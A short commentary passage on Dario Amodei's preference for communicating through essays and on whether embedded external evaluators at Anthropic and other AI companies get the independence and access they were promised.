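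Amodei may also have chosen the form that suits him, the essay. Weinberg writes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem* that Amodei struggles to control his strained facial expressions in interviews and sends his most important messages through essays on his own website. The maker of the calmness video thought text conveys distress much more easily than calm. Amodei's essays suggest that a writer can at least keep distress out of a text, though his staff also see him in person.

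Embedded evaluators could help staff and the public decide whether a leader's calm is justified. Infobae reports that they could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings. By December, however, Zvi thought AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.
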